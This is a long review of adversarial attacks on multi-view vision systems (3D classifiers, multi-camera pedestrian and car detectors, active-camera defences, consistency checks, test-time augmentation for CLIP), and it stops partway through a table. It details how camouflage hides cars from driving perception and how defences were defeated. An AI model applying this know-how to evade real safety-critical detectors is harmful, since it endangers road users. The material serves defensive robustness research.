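
Su, Gadelha and colleagues (2018), in *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers*, altered an object's shape instead of its pictures, which is closer to attacking a real object. They represented each object as a grid of about 30 × 30 × 30 small cubes, called voxels, each with an occupancy between 0 (empty) and 1 (full). A simple renderer produced six pictures of the object, one from each direction along the three axes, and an MVCNN classified them.

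The renderer adds up the occupancy $V$ of the voxels along each line of sight and computes the brightness of the pixel as

$$P = 1-\exp\Big(-\sum_k V_k\Big)$$

This formula is differentiable, so the attack can use gradients. The six pictures are always consistent because they all show the same altered object.

The researchers chose 200 objects and two target labels for each. One target was the label to which the multi-view network gave its lowest score. The other was the label that got the lowest score from VoxNet, a network that takes the voxels directly. For each of the 400 cases, they looked for the smallest change per voxel that produced the target label:

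| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Targets reached | Average smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view, pretrained on ImageNet | 88.2% | 399 of 400 | 0.006 |
| Multi-view, not pretrained | 84.4% | 290 of 400 | 0.041 |
| VoxNet | 85.6% | 370 of 400 | 0.061 |

The pretrained multi-view network was very easy to fool, even though the attack had to produce an unlikely label using one shape for all six views. Pooling the views doesn't prevent an attack that targets all of them.

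Training made a large difference. The two multi-view networks pool their views in the same way, but fooling the one without pretraining took changes about seven times as large. The number of targets reached is less informative, because the search allowed changes of up to 0.9 per voxel, which is nearly enough to turn any object into a real example of the target category. When the attack still failed, the search had probably got stuck.

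The comparison with VoxNet doesn't isolate the effect of pooling either. Each pixel adds up about 30 voxels. If every voxel along an empty line of sight rises by 0.006, the sum rises by 0.18 and the pixel brightens by about 16% of the full range. Tiny changes to the voxels can therefore make fairly large changes to the pictures, which may explain part of the tenfold difference. Partly filled voxels have no obvious physical counterpart, so an attacker couldn't simply print these shapes.

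Su and colleagues didn't attack a version of the network that received only one of the six pictures, so their results can't show whether a network is harder to fool with six views than with one. Sun and Sun included single-view networks but altered each picture separately. A better test of pooling would be to paint one object and attack both an MVCNN and a single-view network with the same layers, using the same budget for each. The linear model predicts that the MVCNN would be harder to fool if the gradients from the different views disagreed.

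### Reconstructing a scene from up to 25 pictures

An attack on the Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer (VGGT) shows how the number of views affects the attack's strength. VGGT takes one or more pictures of a scene and, instead of classifying objects, estimates the camera positions, the distance to each visible surface, and a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene.

Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, trained a second network to produce a separate perturbation for each picture. They measured how far VGGT's point cloud moved from the one it produced with clean pictures. For photographs of everyday objects, a larger number in this table means a stronger attack:

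| Perturbation | 1 picture | 25 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.678 | 0.672 |
| One fixed pattern for all scenes | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Optimised for each scene (20 steps) | 1.889 | 2.00 |
| Produced by the second network | 1.995 | 2.047 |

The attacks that adapted to the scene did not weaken when VGGT received more pictures. The fixed pattern did no more damage than random noise even with one picture, so the number of views can't explain its failure.

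Extra views did help VGGT when the perturbations were poorly coordinated. Song and colleagues removed the part of their attack network that exchanges information between pictures, and the attack then weakened as the number of views grew. With 32 pictures, VGGT recovered recognisable fragments of the scene. This is evidence that pooling can correct errors even when the attacker has altered every picture, as long as the errors aren't consistent across pictures.

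The attack tries to pull every point towards the same location, and once the cloud has collapsed, the distance can't grow much further. The measure may therefore hide some differences between small and large numbers of views.

### Patterns made for a different network

Much of the apparent strength of multi-view models comes from tests in which the attacker made the perturbations on a different model. Sun and Sun's transferred attack altered all 12 pictures, so MVCNN had no clean view to rely on, yet it lost only about half as much accuracy as under the direct attack. When the perturbations were made on the network trained on 12 joined pictures, MVCNN lost only about 8 points. These differences come from how the perturbations were made, since MVCNN pooled its views the same way each time.

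Object detectors show the same effect more strongly. Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *Fool the Hydra*, used recordings from Wildtrack, in which seven synchronised cameras film people walking around a courtyard. The detector MVDet extracts features from each picture, projects them onto a map of the ground, and combines the seven maps to work out where people are standing. The researchers report multiple object detection accuracy (MODA), which counts both kinds of mistake:

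$$\text{MODA}=1-\frac{\text{people missed}+\text{false detections}}{\text{people present}}$$

A detector that misses seven of 100 people and reports six who aren't there has a MODA of 0.87, about what MVDet achieves without an attack.

The researchers digitally added a patch to every person in all seven views. They began with two existing patches designed to hide people from single-view detectors. The damage grew with the number of views that contained the patches, but was limited even with all seven. They then made a patch for MVDet itself. At each step, they computed the gradient for every copy of the patch in every view, resized the gradients to the patch's size and averaged them, much as EOT does.

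| Patch | MODA, MVDet | MODA, MVDeTr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Existing patch against the detector YOLO | 0.783 | 0.903 |
| Existing patch that resembles a natural image | 0.624 | 0.903 |
| Patch made for all of MVDet's views | 0.229 | 0.903 |

A patch made for MVDet cut the share of people the model found from 93.2% to 27.1%. Tarchoun and colleagues attribute the weakness of existing patches to the way the model shares information between views. But those patches were made to attack other detectors, so the difference in architecture could explain much of the result.

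MVDeTr closely resembles MVDet. Both use the same seven cameras, process each picture with the same kind of network, and project the features onto the ground. The main difference is that MVDeTr combines the features with a transformer, which can draw on selected points from all the views. The patch that nearly disabled MVDet had no measurable effect on MVDeTr. Since both use the same number of views, that number can't explain why the patch failed against MVDeTr.

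A redesigned attack removed most of this protection. It causes detection errors and also pushes the transformer's attention towards irrelevant parts of the pictures. When these two goals conflict, the attack corrects the gradients to reduce the conflict. The new patch lowered MVDeTr's MODA by 62.57%, to about 0.34, and the share of people detected by 46.09%, to about 50%. These figures imply that false detections also rose, from about three to about 16 per 100 people.

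The redesigned attack also puts a single patch in each camera's picture instead of one on every person, so it doesn't show that people could hide from MVDeTr by wearing a pattern. The more important result for a defender is that MVDeTr seemed immune to three patches and then failed against the first one designed for it.

### Driving systems with six cameras

Self-driving systems often combine images from six cameras into a single overhead map of the car's surroundings. These cameras point outwards, so another car usually appears in only one or two of the images. MVCNN and the Wildtrack detectors use cameras that face inwards, so they get several views of the same object. A driving system therefore has much less overlapping evidence to correct an error with.

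In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a paint pattern to hide a car from detectors that combine several camera views. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses cars or reports false ones. In simulation, one such detector, BEVFormer, scored 0.618 on a car with ordinary paint. Five patterns designed to fool single-view detectors lowered the score only to between 0.559 and 0.593, while the new pattern lowered it to 0.191.

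It would be easy to credit the six cameras for the failure of the older patterns, and to assume that the new one worked because its designers simulated all six. But Lyu and colleagues also optimised patterns directly against BEVFormer with other loss functions:

| What the attack tries to change | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary paint) | 0.618 |
| The detector's confidence scores | 0.564 |
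| All features in the overhead map | 0.612 |
| Features near the car in the overhead map | 0.191 |

Attacking the confidence scores, as most earlier methods do, worked no better than the best patterns made for single-view detectors. The successful attack compares the overhead map with one from an identical scene without the car, and changes the paint until the area around the car looks empty on the map. This area is only about 3% of the map, so an attack on the whole map responds mostly to irrelevant regions. A researcher who tried only the first two attacks would have concluded that BEVFormer was hard to fool.

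The pattern also transferred better than the one made for MVDet. It roughly halved the scores of three models that mark out vehicles on an overhead map, although the attack had used only BEVFormer. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the similar overhead features that all these models rely on. A model that the attacker has not used therefore gives less protection if it shares the part that the attack targets.

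The camouflage's effect still varied with the car's position. Across 24 combinations of direction and distance, the average precision ranged from 0.001 to 0.641. The highest value is slightly above the overall score for ordinary paint, so the camouflage seems to have had no effect at that position. Each combination had only 40 samples, but the attack clearly fails from some positions, which the overall average doesn't show.

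For a physical test, the researchers covered a full-size Audi with the printed pattern and photographed it with six cameras. The pattern hid the car in 49.6% of the cases in which BEVFormer had detected it with normal paint. Against three detectors that the attack had not used, the average was 51.18%, compared with about 36% for the best earlier camouflage.

Lyu and colleagues also retrained BEVFormer on 500 samples of the camouflaged car, which raised its average precision from 0.191 to 0.615. However, they tested the retrained detector on the same camouflage and didn't optimise a new pattern against the detector, so the result doesn't show how well it would resist an adaptive attack.

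### Three cameras without pooling

A system can use several cameras without combining their pictures in one network. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023), Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues placed three cameras in a row, 70 centimetres apart, to imitate the front of a self-driving car, and ran a separate copy of the object detector YOLOv3 for each camera. They showed patches on a screen at three distances and counted a camera as fooled if its detector reported the attacker's target, such as a person or a stop sign, with a score above 50%.

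They compared their own method, Transcender-MC, with ShapeShifter, which Chen and colleagues had used on stop signs. At each training step, Transcender-MC places the patch on a simulated 3D object and renders it from three camera positions. The table combines the results for four target labels: person, car, traffic light and stop sign.

| | ShapeShifter | Transcender-MC |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled at least one camera | 51% | 71% |
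| Fooled all three cameras | 22% | 33% |

Optimising for several cameras therefore helped by either measure. But among the patches that fooled at least one camera, the share that fooled all three rose only from about 43% to 46%. The new method mainly produced more patches that worked on at least one camera, and did little to make those patches more likely to fool all three.

The cameras' errors were also far from independent. If they had been independent and equally likely, a 71% chance of fooling at least one camera would correspond to only about a 4% chance of fooling all three. The errors were related partly because some patches were better than others. The cameras were also close together and used identical detectors, so a patch that fooled one had a good chance of fooling its neighbours.

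Turning the object hindered the attacker more than adding cameras did. From the front, 48% of ShapeShifter's patches with "person" as their target fooled all three cameras, but only 3% did when the researchers rendered them on a flat billboard, turned it at random and showed the result on the screen. Transcender-MC's "person" patches succeeded 22% of the time in this test and 15% of the time on a T-shirt, which was not among the training objects.

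The danger to a car would depend on what it does when its cameras disagree. If it reacts whenever any camera reports the attacker's target, 71% of Transcender-MC's attempts across the four labels would have an effect. Patches imitating stop signs and traffic lights did worse than those imitating people and cars. If the car reacts only when all three cameras agree, 33% of attempts would have an effect, but the car would also ignore a real stop sign whenever something blocked one camera's view of it.

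## Can a system expose an attack by moving the camera or comparing views?

The multi-view systems described so far combine whatever pictures their cameras supply. A robot can also move its camera and look again when it can't tell whether an object is a mug or a bowl. A system with several views can treat disagreement between them as a warning instead of averaging it away.

### How Embodied Active Defense chooses its next view

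Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, trained a system (EAD for short) that moves its camera in response to what it has already seen. It has two parts. The perception model takes the current picture $o_t$ and a running summary of the earlier pictures, called the belief $b_{t-1}$. It outputs a label $\hat{y}_t$ and an updated belief $b_t$:

$$\{\hat{y}_t,\ b_t\}=f(o_t,\ b_{t-1})$$

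The policy model then uses the new belief to set how far and in which direction the camera turns. The camera takes another picture from there, and the cycle repeats for up to four steps.

A useful next view is one that makes the label less uncertain. The entropy $H$ of the label probabilities measures this uncertainty, and is zero when one label has all the probability. Wu and colleagues show that, with an idealised loss and unlimited data, training leads to a policy that picks the movement with the largest reduction in entropy:

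$$H(y\mid b_{t-1})-H(y\mid b_{t-1},\ o_t)$$

This policy is greedy, because it looks only one step ahead.

Training adjusts both models to reduce the error in the predicted label. The perception model first trains alone on random views, since an untrained one would give the policy misleading feedback. The two models then train together in a differentiable simulator, which makes it possible to calculate how a camera movement affected the error. About 40% of the training examples contain a patch of random coloured noise. Wu and colleagues used noise instead of adversarial patterns so that the defence wouldn't depend on one kind of attack. Random noise could in principle produce any patch, but a training run can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

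### Faces behind adversarial glasses

The main test was face recognition, in which a network decides whether two pictures show the same person. Wu and colleagues turned photographs into simulated 3D heads and added glasses carrying an adversarial patch that covered 8% of the picture. The attacker wanted either to impersonate a chosen person or to avoid recognition. The camera could turn only about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down, so it couldn't see around the glasses.

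The table shows how often impersonation succeeded as the researchers added parts of the defence. One patch was optimised for a single view and the other for a range of views within 15 degrees.

| System | Single-view patch | Many-view patch |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, no defence | 100% | 98% |
| Random views, simply pooled | 4% | 77% |
| Random views, learned belief | 18% | 31% |
| Learned belief and learned movements | 3% | 11% |
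| The same, also trained on noise patches | 4% | 7% |

Moving the camera at random defeats most patches designed for a single view, but it helps much less against patches designed for many views. Against those, most of the improvement comes from training the system to combine images and choose where to look next.

Wu and colleagues also tested four attacks that took the defence into account. One optimised the patch over random camera movements, another was designed to corrupt the belief, and a third was designed to make the policy keep the camera still. The fourth followed the true gradient through all four steps. The best of these attacks succeeded in 9.4% of impersonation attempts and 22.1% of dodging attempts.

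The attack with the true gradient reached only 7.3% and 15.8%, though it should have been the strongest. Wu and colleagues suggest that its gradients may have vanished or exploded. It evidently missed patches that a cruder method found, so a better optimiser might also beat 22.1%. Larger patches help the attacker too. When the glasses covered 12% of the picture instead of 8%, the many-view patch's success rate at dodging rose from 14% to 35%.

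On faces without patches, the defence improved accuracy from 88.9% to 90.5%. Random camera movement alone reached 90.4%, so the extra pictures probably explain the gain. The main drawback in use is the time it takes. The computation takes about 11.5 milliseconds per face, but a real camera would also have to move between pictures, and a fixed security camera can't move.

EAD did less well with an object detector. In 360 simulated street scenes with adversarial patches on billboards, three attacks lowered the detector's average precision from 46.6% to between 30.6% and 34.2%. EAD raised it to about 39%, recovering roughly half the loss, and left precision on clean scenes unchanged.

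### What the reinforced version changed

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that EAD's greedy policy often returned to views it had already seen. Longer searches were also impractical because following the gradient through just four steps can take nearly 90 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Their new version, Rein-EAD, uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. It doesn't need a differentiable simulator and can take up to 16 steps. The reward at step $t$ is

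$$r_t=\mathcal{L}(\hat{y}_{t-1},y)-\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{y}_t,y)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The reward is positive if the new picture has clearly reduced the loss. When the rewards for a search of $H$ steps are discounted by $\gamma$ per step and added up, all the losses in the middle cancel, leaving $\mathcal{L}(\hat{y}_0,y)-\gamma^H\mathcal{L}(\hat{y}_H,y)$. The camera can therefore pass through an unhelpful view on its way to a better one without lowering the total.

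The reward depends on the true label, which is available during training. When Yang and colleagues instead rewarded the system only for becoming more certain, the many-view patch succeeded at impersonation 11.4% of the time, up from 7.4%, probably because this reward also reinforces confident wrong answers.

The other change concerns the training patches. Rein-EAD replaces random noise with patches that the researchers optimised in advance against the underlying image network.

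On faces, Rein-EAD was no better than EAD against the ordinary many-view patch, and its accuracy without patches was lower (89.0% versus 90.5%). It did better against adaptive attacks, where its worst result for dodging was 14.4%, compared with 22.1% for EAD.

Yang and colleagues also tested an image classifier on 3D scans of real objects in 176 categories. They put a patch on the front of each object, covering 20% of the object's area in the front view. The comparison below includes a classifier adversarially trained with patches. The first two attacks apparently targeted only the original classifier, while the third also took the defence into account.

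| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Rein-EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for one view | 100% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| Optimised for many views | 96.2% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 59.8% | 29.0% |

Rein-EAD labelled 88.9% of unaltered objects correctly, compared with 88.2% for the undefended classifier. It is only slightly better than adversarial training against attackers who ignore the defence. It is much better against an adaptive attacker, though the attack still succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

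The camera could move much more here than in the face test, up to 90 degrees to either side and all the way up to a view from above. From some of these positions, a patch on the front would be almost out of sight, so part of the protection may come from seeing less of the patch. That helps against an attacker who can only attach a sticker, but it wouldn't help if the paint covered every side.

The adaptive attacks on Rein-EAD also have limits. Yang and colleagues couldn't run the true-gradient attack over 16 steps because it needed too much memory. In the dodging test, the attack that optimised over random camera movements succeeded 8.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a patch designed without accounting for the defence. An attacker who knows the defence could use the ordinary patch instead, so the adaptive attack must have been poorly optimised.

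More views also can't replace information that the patch hides. When a patch covered the face of a green doll, Rein-EAD kept labelling the doll "broccoli". Like the EAD experiments, all these tests took place in simulation.

### Turning disagreement into an alarm

A consistency check looks for signs that something is wrong without changing the label. The simplest version compares labels from different cameras or successive frames. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes other checks for object detectors. One looks for objects that keep appearing and disappearing, and another learns the normal size of a detected box at each position in the picture.

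*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives an example in which a car recognises a stop sign for three frames before an attacker changes the label to "speed limit". A real stop sign doesn't turn into a speed limit sign, so the change reveals the attack. But if stickers on the sign had fooled the car from the first frame, the label would not have changed, and this check would have missed the attack.

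Other checks compare an object's label with its movement. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes one of these, PercepGuard. A network predicts the type of object, such as a car or a pedestrian, only from how the object's box moves and changes size over time. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. This can expose a car that the detector labels as a pedestrian in every frame, because the car still moves like a car. A check that only compared labels between frames would miss this error.

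*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to compare the views. The network receives pictures from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two moments 0.05 seconds apart. It classifies them as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or digital noise that creates ghost objects. The network was trained on labelled examples of these attacks, so it may detect them by their appearance rather than by inconsistencies between the pictures.

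### Setting the threshold

A consistency check needs a rule for how much disagreement to tolerate. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), illustrates the choice, although it compares two models on one picture instead of two views. Its score is based on the share of detected objects whose position and label both models agree on, and the check raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, it raised false alarms on clean pictures, and with 0.2 it missed attacks.

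Ordinary viewpoint errors make this choice harder when the check compares views. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of the views of untouched objects. A system photographs each object from 12 sides and raises an alarm if too many labels differ from the most common one. The table shows how often an untouched object would cause a false alarm and how often the printed turtle, which was labelled "rifle" in 82% of its photographs, would pass as a rifle. Both rates are calculated by treating the views as independent.

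| Differing labels allowed | False alarms on untouched objects | Turtle passes as a rifle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 9% |
| 1 | 12% | 34% |
| 2 | 2% | 63% |

A strict check stops most attacks but raises a false alarm for nearly half of ordinary objects. Allowing two differing labels nearly eliminates the false alarms but lets the turtle pass more than half the time. In reality, errors in different views are correlated, which reduces false alarms under the strict rule but also helps the turtle pass.

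A video system can also wait before raising an alarm, because detectors sometimes lose an object briefly without any attack. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) ignores inconsistencies that last fewer than a set number of frames. This limit matches how long the tracking software keeps an object on record after it is no longer detected. The rolling majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017 also smooths over brief errors, but it doesn't flag them.

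### Detection rates, and what the attacker knew

*FlyTrap* (2025) reports that PercepGuard had a 99% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate in its original tests. Even that false alarm rate could make the system hard to use in practice. If one object in 1,000 is under attack, it produces about 50 false alarms for every attack detected.

*Fight Fire with Fire* tested PercepGuard on 147 new sequences in which an attack made a detector label cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

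*FlyTrap* then tested PercepGuard against an attack designed to stay consistent over time. The detection rate was 2.8%, lower than the rate at which PercepGuard had flagged ordinary scenes in the original tests, so it offered no protection against this attack. The attack was aimed at cameras that follow a moving target, and the researchers had to adapt PercepGuard to that task, which may explain part of the drop.

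Other high detection rates come from tests in which the attacker didn't try to evade the check. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit report a 99.9% chance that a random clean picture gets a higher consistency score than a random attacked one. But the attacker had optimised each picture against only one of the two models being compared. An attacker who knew about the check would try to make both models report the same false objects.

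*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a check for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The check uses objects' earlier movement to predict where they should be, then compares this with where the detector finds them. It detected fake cars with a reported success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%. The paper leaves to future work attackers who insert a fake car into consecutive frames, who could make the car move plausibly.

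Sahu and colleagues also set adaptive attacks aside, arguing that they may need too much computation to work against a real-time system. That argument is weaker for a printed pattern, because the attacker can spend days computing it before the car arrives. Attackers are also starting to aim for consistency. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on driving systems meant to keep the altered video coherent from one frame to the next.

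### Why agreement isn't enough

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *GhostSplat* that some defences based on consistency can't remove a false object that looks right from every side. In their attack, someone changes the parameters of a network that turns a few photographs into a 3D scene made of Gaussian splats, then publishes it for others to download. If the input photographs contain a certain faint pattern, the network adds an object that isn't there. The attack worked in 96% of 200 new scenes.

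The proposition is about a defence that takes pictures of a scene from several viewpoints and replaces them with the closest set that a single 3D scene could produce. The network always outputs a single 3D scene, so its pictures already form such a set, even if they contain a false object. The defence therefore leaves them unchanged.

Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler defence that takes the median across five views. The median removed every false object that appeared in only one view, but the attack's success rate stayed at 98% when the object appeared consistently in all the views. The proof doesn't cover defences that use other information, such as a trusted picture of the scene or an inspection of the input photographs. Retraining the network on clean data removed the false object completely, but only with a high enough learning rate. At lower rates, the attack still worked in 60%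 to 80% of scenes.

The proposition applies only partly to a classifier. Photographs of a painted mug all show the same real object, so their geometry is consistent, and a check of geometry alone won't flag the paint. But the classifier may give those photographs different labels, which a label check would flag. The proof therefore doesn't show that a painted object will pass a label check, or how hard it would be to make one that does.

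However, if the classifier labels the mug "bowl" from every side, it gives the same labels as it would for a real bowl, so no rule that uses only those labels can tell the two apart.

An attacker who edits the image files of 12 photographs of a mug separately may get the label "bowl" every time, so comparing the labels wouldn't reveal the attack. The same spot on the mug has slightly different noise in each file, which a geometric check could in principle detect. In practice, noise of a few brightness steps might be hard to distinguish from reflections and ordinary camera noise.

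### One view, one patch or the whole surface

An attacker who can alter only one view is the easiest to stop. A second camera or a small camera movement provides an unaltered picture, so the system either recovers the correct label or gets labels that disagree. But it can detect a disagreement only if it classifies the views separately. Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, found that altering only some of the frames was enough to fool detectors that combine several frames inside one network. Such a detector gives a single answer for all the frames, so the system has no separate answers to compare.

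A flat patch stays in place when the camera moves, so an attacker can optimise it for many views. Rein-EAD stops most such patches, especially when it can move far enough to see the object's other sides. Comparing views from cameras that are close together is less effective. In the three-camera experiment by Răduţoiu and colleagues, nearly half of the patches that fooled any camera fooled all three. Those patches would have caused no disagreement between the views, although they weren't designed to evade a consistency check.

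Neither EAD nor Rein-EAD has been tested against an attacker who can paint the whole object, and there are reasons to expect both to do worse. A painted turtle has no unaltered side for the camera to move to. Most views are classified as "rifle", so gathering more views may only increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer. Even if a few views are classified as "turtle", the system can't identify those as the correct ones.

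A consistency check could still expose some painted objects. If the attacker accepts any wrong label, the labels may differ between views. This could happen with the running shoe that fooled a classifier from every side. To pass the check, the attacker needs a targeted attack that produces the same wrong label from nearly every side. Against such an attack, the system needs evidence other than the labels, such as a laser scan of the turtle's shape, which paint doesn't change.

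## Do altered copies of one photograph protect as well as real viewpoints?

Many papers on defending classifiers use "view" to mean an augmented copy, such as a crop, a flip or a noisy version of the one photograph the system received. Making copies is much cheaper than installing more cameras, but the copies contain only pixels that the attacker has already had a chance to change. If a photograph of a mug hides the handle, so do all its crops and flips. A second camera might capture the handle, or a side of the mug that the attacker never touched.

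Copies could be harder to attack than real viewpoints in one respect. An attacker who edits 12 separate photographs can give each its own perturbation, but 12 copies of one photograph all inherit the same one. In the linear model, that shared perturbation must be larger if the copies' gradients disagree, as with paint on a mug. But copies that differ only by a little noise probably have very similar gradients. If the cosine similarity between their gradients is 0.9, 12 copies require a perturbation only 5% larger than one copy does.

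### What averaging can and can't remove

The basic defence makes $V$ copies of the picture $x$ with random transformations $t_1,\dots,t_V$, runs the classifier $f$ on each copy, and averages the scores:

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} f(t_i(x))$$

*Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences for CLIP, including a plain averaging method called TTE. On 16 datasets, an attack with a budget of 1/255 lowered CLIP's average accuracy from 61.5% to 3.5%. With TTE, average accuracy was 32.9% under attack and 61.8% on clean pictures. But the attack targeted CLIP without the averaging. Perturbations made for one fixed image are often fragile, so even crude changes to the image can undo some of them.

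Plain averaging does much worse against larger perturbations. In a comparison in *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which introduces a newer defence, TTE's accuracy falls to single digits by 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255.

Liu and colleagues also give a statistical argument for averaging. If the copies' predictions vary independently, averaging $L$ of them divides the variance by $L$. This reduces random differences between copies, but not an error they all share. Suppose "bowl" has an average score of 0.55 over all possible crops of an altered photograph, and "mug" has 0.40. A single crop might still score higher for "mug", but the average over 32 crops will almost always be higher for "bowl".

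### How much the copies add to Self-Calibrated Consistency

Self-Calibrated Consistency (SCC) combines averaging with a counterattack, the defender's own perturbation of the picture. CLIP labels a picture by comparing its features with those of a short caption for each class. SCC first changes the pixels to push the picture's features away from where the attacker left them. It then averages the predictions for copies of the result to get a provisional label. Next, it computes a correction that moves the received picture's features towards this label and away from the closest competing label. Finally, it makes two copies of the corrected picture, using a flip and random noise, and averages their scores.

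On CIFAR-10, SCC raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 0.74% to 59.18% at a budget of 1/255, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 85.12% to 82.24%. The defence may change each pixel value by up to 4/255, four times as much as the attacker. Averages over the 16 datasets show where the improvement comes from:

| Version | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 2.7% |
| Basic counterattack | 39.2% |
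| Counterattack guided by the provisional label | 39.8% |
| Basic counterattack, final scores averaged over copies | 48.0% |
| Full SCC | 51.7% |

Averaging the final scores accounts for 9 to 12 of the 49 percentage points gained. Most of the gain comes from the counterattack, which doesn't need multiple copies. At a budget of 4/255, full SCC averaged 27.9% accuracy.

Liu and colleagues call their attacks adaptive in one place but elsewhere say the attacker had no access to SCC's test-time operations. The 59.18% therefore measures how well SCC repairs pictures altered to fool ordinary CLIP, not how hard SCC itself is to fool.

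This assumption is common in work on CLIP. *FPT-Noise* (2025), for example, assumes that attackers have the model's weights and gradients but don't know about the defence. That could happen if a company downloads CLIP and adds a secret defence, but the protection might not last once attackers learn of it. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) warns that existing test-time defences are still vulnerable to attacks designed around them. *ATAC* (2025), which uses altered copies of an image to correct CLIP's features, however, reports some remaining robustness against such attacks.

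### How attackers defeated random transformations

Researchers had tried using randomly altered copies several years earlier. An attacker who follows the gradient for one random crop gets a perturbation suited to that crop, but the system will probably draw a different crop. This mismatch made early randomised defences look strong.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got around this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by using Expectation over Transformation (EOT). They averaged gradients over the defence's random transformations instead of over camera positions. The attacker needs to know how the defender chooses crops, but not which crops the defender will draw.

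One of the defences they attacked randomly resized each picture and padded it with black pixels. Its designers had tested an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizings. Accuracy under that attack was 32.8%, and they dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times out of ten. The earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set, much as a pattern optimised on 60 video frames can fail on new ones.

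EOT also defeated random cropping and rescaling. Other defences clean up the picture in ways that have no useful gradient. To attack these, Athalye and colleagues ran the clean-up normally but ignored it when computing the gradient. This works because the cleaned picture is nearly the same as the original.

Averaging gradients isn't always enough, though. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) built the strongest random-transformation defence they could. It applied a random sequence of changes, such as noise, blur and rotation, to several copies of an image and averaged the resulting probabilities. They attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 16/255. AutoAttack in the table is a standard set of four attacks.

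| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Improved attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

The Imagenette defence would have appeared to work well if tested only with ordinary EOT. Ordinary EOT averages the losses from each copy, so the attack is optimised to fool every copy. The system's answer depends only on the pooled scores, which the improved attack targets instead. The improved attack also uses an optimiser that handles noisy gradients better, but it still needs more than 1,000 steps before accuracy stops falling quickly.

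The defence provided some protection on CIFAR-10, since the same kind of network without it scored 0% under attack. But two adversarially trained networks that used no random transformations scored 45.3% and 46.9% on CIFAR-10, and 37.1% and 33.2% on Imagenette.

Randomness can also help an attacker who can try several times, because the same picture may get a different label each time. When Sitawarin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the picture was misclassified at least once during AutoAttack, accuracy on Imagenette fell from 85.5% to 77.3%.

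When an attack fails, it's hard to tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence's gradients are misleading the attack, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or the success rate failing to rise when larger changes to the image are allowed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution that a defence can show none of these signs and still seem strong because of misleading gradients.

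### Four resolutions of one picture

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) uses altered copies of one picture to imitate human vision. People see objects from many angles and distances, and their eyes constantly make small movements, so the brain works with a stream of images. The defence turns a CIFAR picture into four versions, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. It adds noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, enlarges the versions to the same size, and feeds all four to one network. This imitates changes of distance and small eye movements, but it can't show the network another side of the object.

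The defence also pools predictions from several layers of the network, because predictions from earlier layers are often still correct when an attack fools the final layer. Its pooling rule, CrossMax, is meant to stop a few very confident errors from deciding the result. It first shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's highest score is zero. It then shifts each class's scores so that the class's highest score across layers is zero. Finally, it takes each class's median score across layers, or another rank such as the third-highest.

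Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. The last three rows each add something to the attack in the row above:

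| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
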